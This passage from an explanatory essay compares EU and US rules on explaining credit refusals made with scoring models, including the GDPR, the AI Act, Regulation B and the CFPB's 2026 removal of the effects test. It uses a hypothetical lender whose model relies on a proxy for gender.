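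Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK an explanation. The agency refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets, and lost in court in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the agency had already told her enough. CK sued again, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step was enough, because neither was concise and intelligible. She had to be able to understand which of her data the system used, however complex the system was. If the score she received differed from the real assessment, the agency also had to explain the difference.

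The Court added that the Vienna judges could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" rule out one kind of confounded explanation. A lender could not tell the graduate that it refused her for belonging to the alumnae association if its model never uses that field. But the ruling still allows an explanation that cites a proxy for gender. The lender could write: "We used the college on your application. If you had attended a coeducational college, we would have accepted you." This explanation is short, clear and true. The model did not use gender, so the lender has no reason to mention it.

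It is less clear whether "principles" includes why the college predicts late payment in the lender's records. The Court defined the right in terms of how a company used the applicant's own data, which suggests she could not demand an explanation of how staff had recorded other people's loans.

### Trade secrets and other people's scores

The judges in Vienna had appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert listed the data the agency had used about her, the formula, the value it had given to each factor and the ranges within which different entries counted the same. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that all this was true.

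That list would be the most useful item for someone who suspects a proxy. A year of the college lender's decisions, with the applicants' genders, would show the gap immediately. But the expert wanted the list only to check the agency's honesty, and the Court of Justice did not give CK a right to it.

The Court said that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because access must be decided case by case.

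This removes an easy excuse for withholding information and lets an official see material that the applicant cannot. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work. An authority could therefore compare the college lender's decisions for women and men, if the lender knew their genders. But the ruling does not require it to do so. In a dispute over an explanation, the authority would check whether the model really used the college and would find that it did.

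### What the AI Act asks of lenders and their suppliers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including assessing whether people are creditworthy. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer.

Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Their instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The group figures could expose the college lender's model, but "performance" most naturally means accuracy, so a provider could report how often the model was right about women and about men without giving either group's acceptance rate.

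Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely on it too much. A loan officer could have all these abilities and still see only one file at a time. In the microloan experiment, participants who knew the model was biased often could not tell which of its predictions to overturn.

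The Act's rules on data address the problem more directly. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. For some groups, this requires sensitive information, such as ethnic origin or health, whose use the GDPR restricts. The original Act let these providers use such information to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it.

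Article 4a allows companies to use sensitive data to look for bias but does not require them to. It would change little at the college lender, because the GDPR does not give gender data special protection, so the lender could already compare women with men. It matters more for a feature such as postcode, which may stand in for ethnic origin. Even then, the findings go into records kept for the authorities, and the refused applicant does not receive them.

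The AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about her based on a high-risk system's output. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

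This covers a case the GDPR may miss, in which a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's advice. The college lender could comply by telling the applicant in writing that its model recommended refusal because of her college and that the officer agreed. She would learn that a model was involved, but nothing about the other 999 applicants.

### Whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027

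The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 86 has no start date of its own. It belongs to the Act's chapter on monitoring and enforcement, not the chapter on high-risk systems, so it has probably applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. In principle, a refused applicant could already rely on it.

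She would probably get little from this right before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk appears to be among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that no system qualifies yet. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case is also on hold, so many would not know to ask. The provider's duty to supply the information a lender would need for a good answer is on hold too.

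Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Someone refused by a fully automated system would therefore rely on the GDPR, which has no such delay. Until December 2027, Article 86 could add to existing rights only for people refused by a human acting on a model's recommendation, and they might first have to argue successfully that the system counts as high-risk.

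### BEUC's case for the right, and reasons for doubt

BEUC, a federation of more than 40 national consumer organisations, campaigned for Article 86. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026), it argues that people who don't know how a company reached a decision cannot detect errors or discrimination, and so cannot challenge them. It also expects the right to deter companies from using criteria they would be embarrassed to disclose.

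BEUC bases its reading of Article 86 of the AI Act on the Court of Justice's approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the purpose of an explanation determined how much it had to contain. It also cites *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. BEUC concludes that an explanation under Article 86 must enable people to recognise a breach of the Act or of their fundamental rights.

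It recommends that EU guidelines say so. It also recommends that they encourage companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and require any company that thinks it owes no explanation to refuse with reasons within a short deadline. A person who suspects a breach after reading the explanation would then complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

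This two-step process is the strongest part of the proposal because an authority can run tests that an applicant cannot, but the applicant must first suspect a problem. BEUC says an explanation could reveal that a system used biased data or that nobody had validated it properly. But the "main elements" of a refusal need not include either fact, and a lender with skewed records may not know they are biased.

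BEUC also quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that a right against discrimination requires seeing which factors a decision used. At the college lender, the graduate sees the only factor used in the decision but still does not see the gap.

Bordt and colleagues raised doubts about a company's incentives, and Huang and Grote about making one explanation serve two purposes. Both doubts apply here too. Neither undermines BEUC's argument about errors, since an applicant can recognise a wrong income figure. But they suggest that complaints about proxies will depend on authorities comparing many cases.

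### Credit refusal notices in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974, amended 1976) prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age and other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant has a right to receive them. Unlike the GDPR's right, this duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

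Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's notice "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The lender can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short. But it must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what the factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with creditworthiness.

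The college lender must therefore name the college and cannot substitute a reason that sounds more sensible, as staff at the student lender Earnest allegedly did when their menu of reasons lacked the real one. But it need not disclose three facts that would help an applicant decide whether to complain: the college admits only women, its graduates carry heavy debts, and staff were quicker to record women's loans as late.

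The reasons must also relate only to factors that the scoring system actually used. Like EU law, this rule excludes the alumnae association. It also excludes gender, so a lender that printed "gender" on the notice because one version of Shapley values gives it some credit would break the rule. The rule keeps false reasons out of notices, but here it would also keep out "gender", the only word that pointed to the problem.

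Lenders have some freedom in choosing which reasons for denying credit count as principal. The CFPB accepts several methods and describes two. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average of applicants who only just passed and the other uses the average of all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
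|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 25 | 3 | 40 | 18 |
| Time in job | 18 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 4 |
| College | 5 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 13 |
| Total | 45 | 60 | 15 | 80 | 35 |

Her main problem is her college when she is compared with people who just passed, but her income when she is compared with all applicants. Regulation B does not set how many reasons a lender must give, and the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender could list every factor if there were only three, but with dozens, a proxy might rank second under one comparison and fifth under the other. The lender could then use the comparison that ranks it fifth and leave it out of the notice without saying anything false.

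### Guidance withdrawn in 2025

The CFPB had issued two circulars on how these duties apply to newer models. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to pick the nearest reason from the regulation's sample form if the form did not list the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the many documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025.

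The duty that the circulars interpreted survives their withdrawal because it comes from the regulation and its commentary, which remain in force. A lender that cannot identify the factors behind its model's refusals still cannot write a lawful notice.

Lenders no longer have Circular 2023-03's warning against vague explanations. It had said, for instance, that a lender who cut someone's credit because of where they shopped should probably disclose more than "purchasing history". Such detail can help people spot proxies. "You attended a women's college" shows a link to gender that "college attended" hides, but the commentary allows the vaguer wording.

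### The end of the effects test in federal credit rules

From 1977, Regulation B also allowed challenges to the gap itself, whatever reason the lender gave. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and the regulation called it the "effects test". *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, reproduces the old commentary. Under it, a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender intended no discrimination. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well with less unequal effects.

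This test required the facts that "college attended" leaves out. The lender whose applicants carried heavy debts would have had to explain why it did not ask about debts directly. If debts predicted default as well as the college did, and using them meant refusing fewer women, the lender could have lost.

The lender with skewed records would have had a more convincing defence than it deserved, because its records showed graduates of the women's college paying late more often. To rebut it, someone would have had to discover that staff treated women's loans differently. But the lender would at least have had to justify the gap of 40 percentage points.

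The CFPB abolished the effects test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for such a test. The commentary keeps an exception for proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The law firm Cooley emphasises in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that deliberate use of a proxy therefore remains illegal.

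Intention is hard to find in a model that learned from data. A manager who chose college as a factor in order to keep women out would break the rule, but at the college lender, perhaps nobody chose it. The training process gave college weight because it matched the records, and a lender that later discovered the gap could say it kept the model for its accuracy. An explanation of the model would not help to disprove this, because "college attended" would be accurate whether the factor was a pretext or an accident.

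### The agency's reasons and the critics' reply

The CFPB bases its decision on the wording of the credit law, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other characteristics. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it stressed that the housing law refers to the consequences of actions, in words such as "otherwise make unavailable". The CFPB finds no such words in the credit law. It says that the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, relied only on reports from congressional committees.

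It also gives practical reasons. Fear of liability might lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when designing their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent, or to avoid new methods that could widen access to credit.

Critics answer that "on the basis of" can refer to effects. The Supreme Court used that phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate-impact claims, and Congress passed the credit law three years later. Critics also point out that one section of the Fair Housing Act doesn't mention effects either, yet the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it. The CFPB replies that this section contains an exemption that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted, and that the credit law has nothing similar.

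The critics have a stronger argument from history than from the Act's wording. Federal agencies had accepted the effects test for decades. By the CFPB's own count, two federal appeals courts had found that the Act allows such claims and two more had assumed it, though the agency objects that none analysed the text closely. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. Many argued that the effects test matters most for automated credit models, because intent is so hard to prove there. The CFPB's general reply to policy arguments was that "policy cannot override the law". That may be legally sound, but it doesn't answer the critics' practical point. When a model finds a proxy by itself, usually only the effects test can catch it.

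### Lawsuits and the laws that still cover effects

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a fair-lending group, leads the earlier one. It filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in Washington on 27 May with Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI, which sells software that tests algorithms for discrimination. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders must follow it for now. Written arguments are due to run until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the agency.

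The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations brought the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). In the announcement, Odette Williamson, the center's director of racial justice advocacy, argues that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms, in financial products that use AI.

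Other laws still cover discriminatory effects. The Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages, home improvement loans and loans secured on a home. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling protects claims about such effects under the Act, even though the federal housing department has proposed repealing its own regulation on them. The Act would not help someone refused an ordinary personal loan, and for that kind of credit NCLC directs lawyers to state law. Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, though not all of them cover unintended effects. NCLC considers those of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

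A lender that operates nationally therefore still has a reason to compare its acceptance rates. Several industry groups made this point to the CFPB when they asked it to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race or gender to check their own compliance. Regulation B generally prevents lenders from asking for these details outside mortgage lending.

Some states have also written rules specifically for automated decisions. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required companies using AI for decisions such as lending to give people they refused the principal reasons, and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended discrimination. Laws usually impose these duties separately. Together they address proxies better than either would alone, because a lender would have to look for discrimination even if no applicant suspected it. The legislature has since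 postponed the act at least once.

California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 that give people a right to learn how an automated system reached a significant decision about them. Companies already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply. Borrowers may gain little, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy rules.

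### The duties compared

Under most of these laws, an explanation should report what the model responds to. The table applies each duty to the college lender. The duties in the last two rows, to check for bias or answer for unequal effects, do not depend on an explanation.

| Duty | Who receives the explanation | What must be accurate | Would the gap between women and men show? |
|---|---|---|---|
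| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person refused by an automated decision | Which of her data the system used, and the procedure actually applied | No, only that her college counted |
| AI Act, Article 13, from December 2027 | The lender, from its supplier | How to interpret the output, and the system's accuracy and known risks | Only if the supplier reports acceptance rates by gender |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | The loan officer | The officer's understanding of the output and its limits | Not from individual files |
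| AI Act, Article 86, with little practical effect before December 2027 | The person refused on a model's advice | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, only that a model was involved and her college counted |
| Regulation B refusal notice | The refused applicant | The principal reasons, taken from factors the lender actually used | No, only that her college counted |
| AI Act, Article 10, from December 2027 | Nobody, though authorities can see the supplier's records | The supplier's examination of its data for bias | Yes, if the supplier compares women with men |
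| Fair Housing Act and some state laws on effects | Nobody | Each group's results and the lender's justification | Yes, if someone knows or can estimate the applicants' genders |
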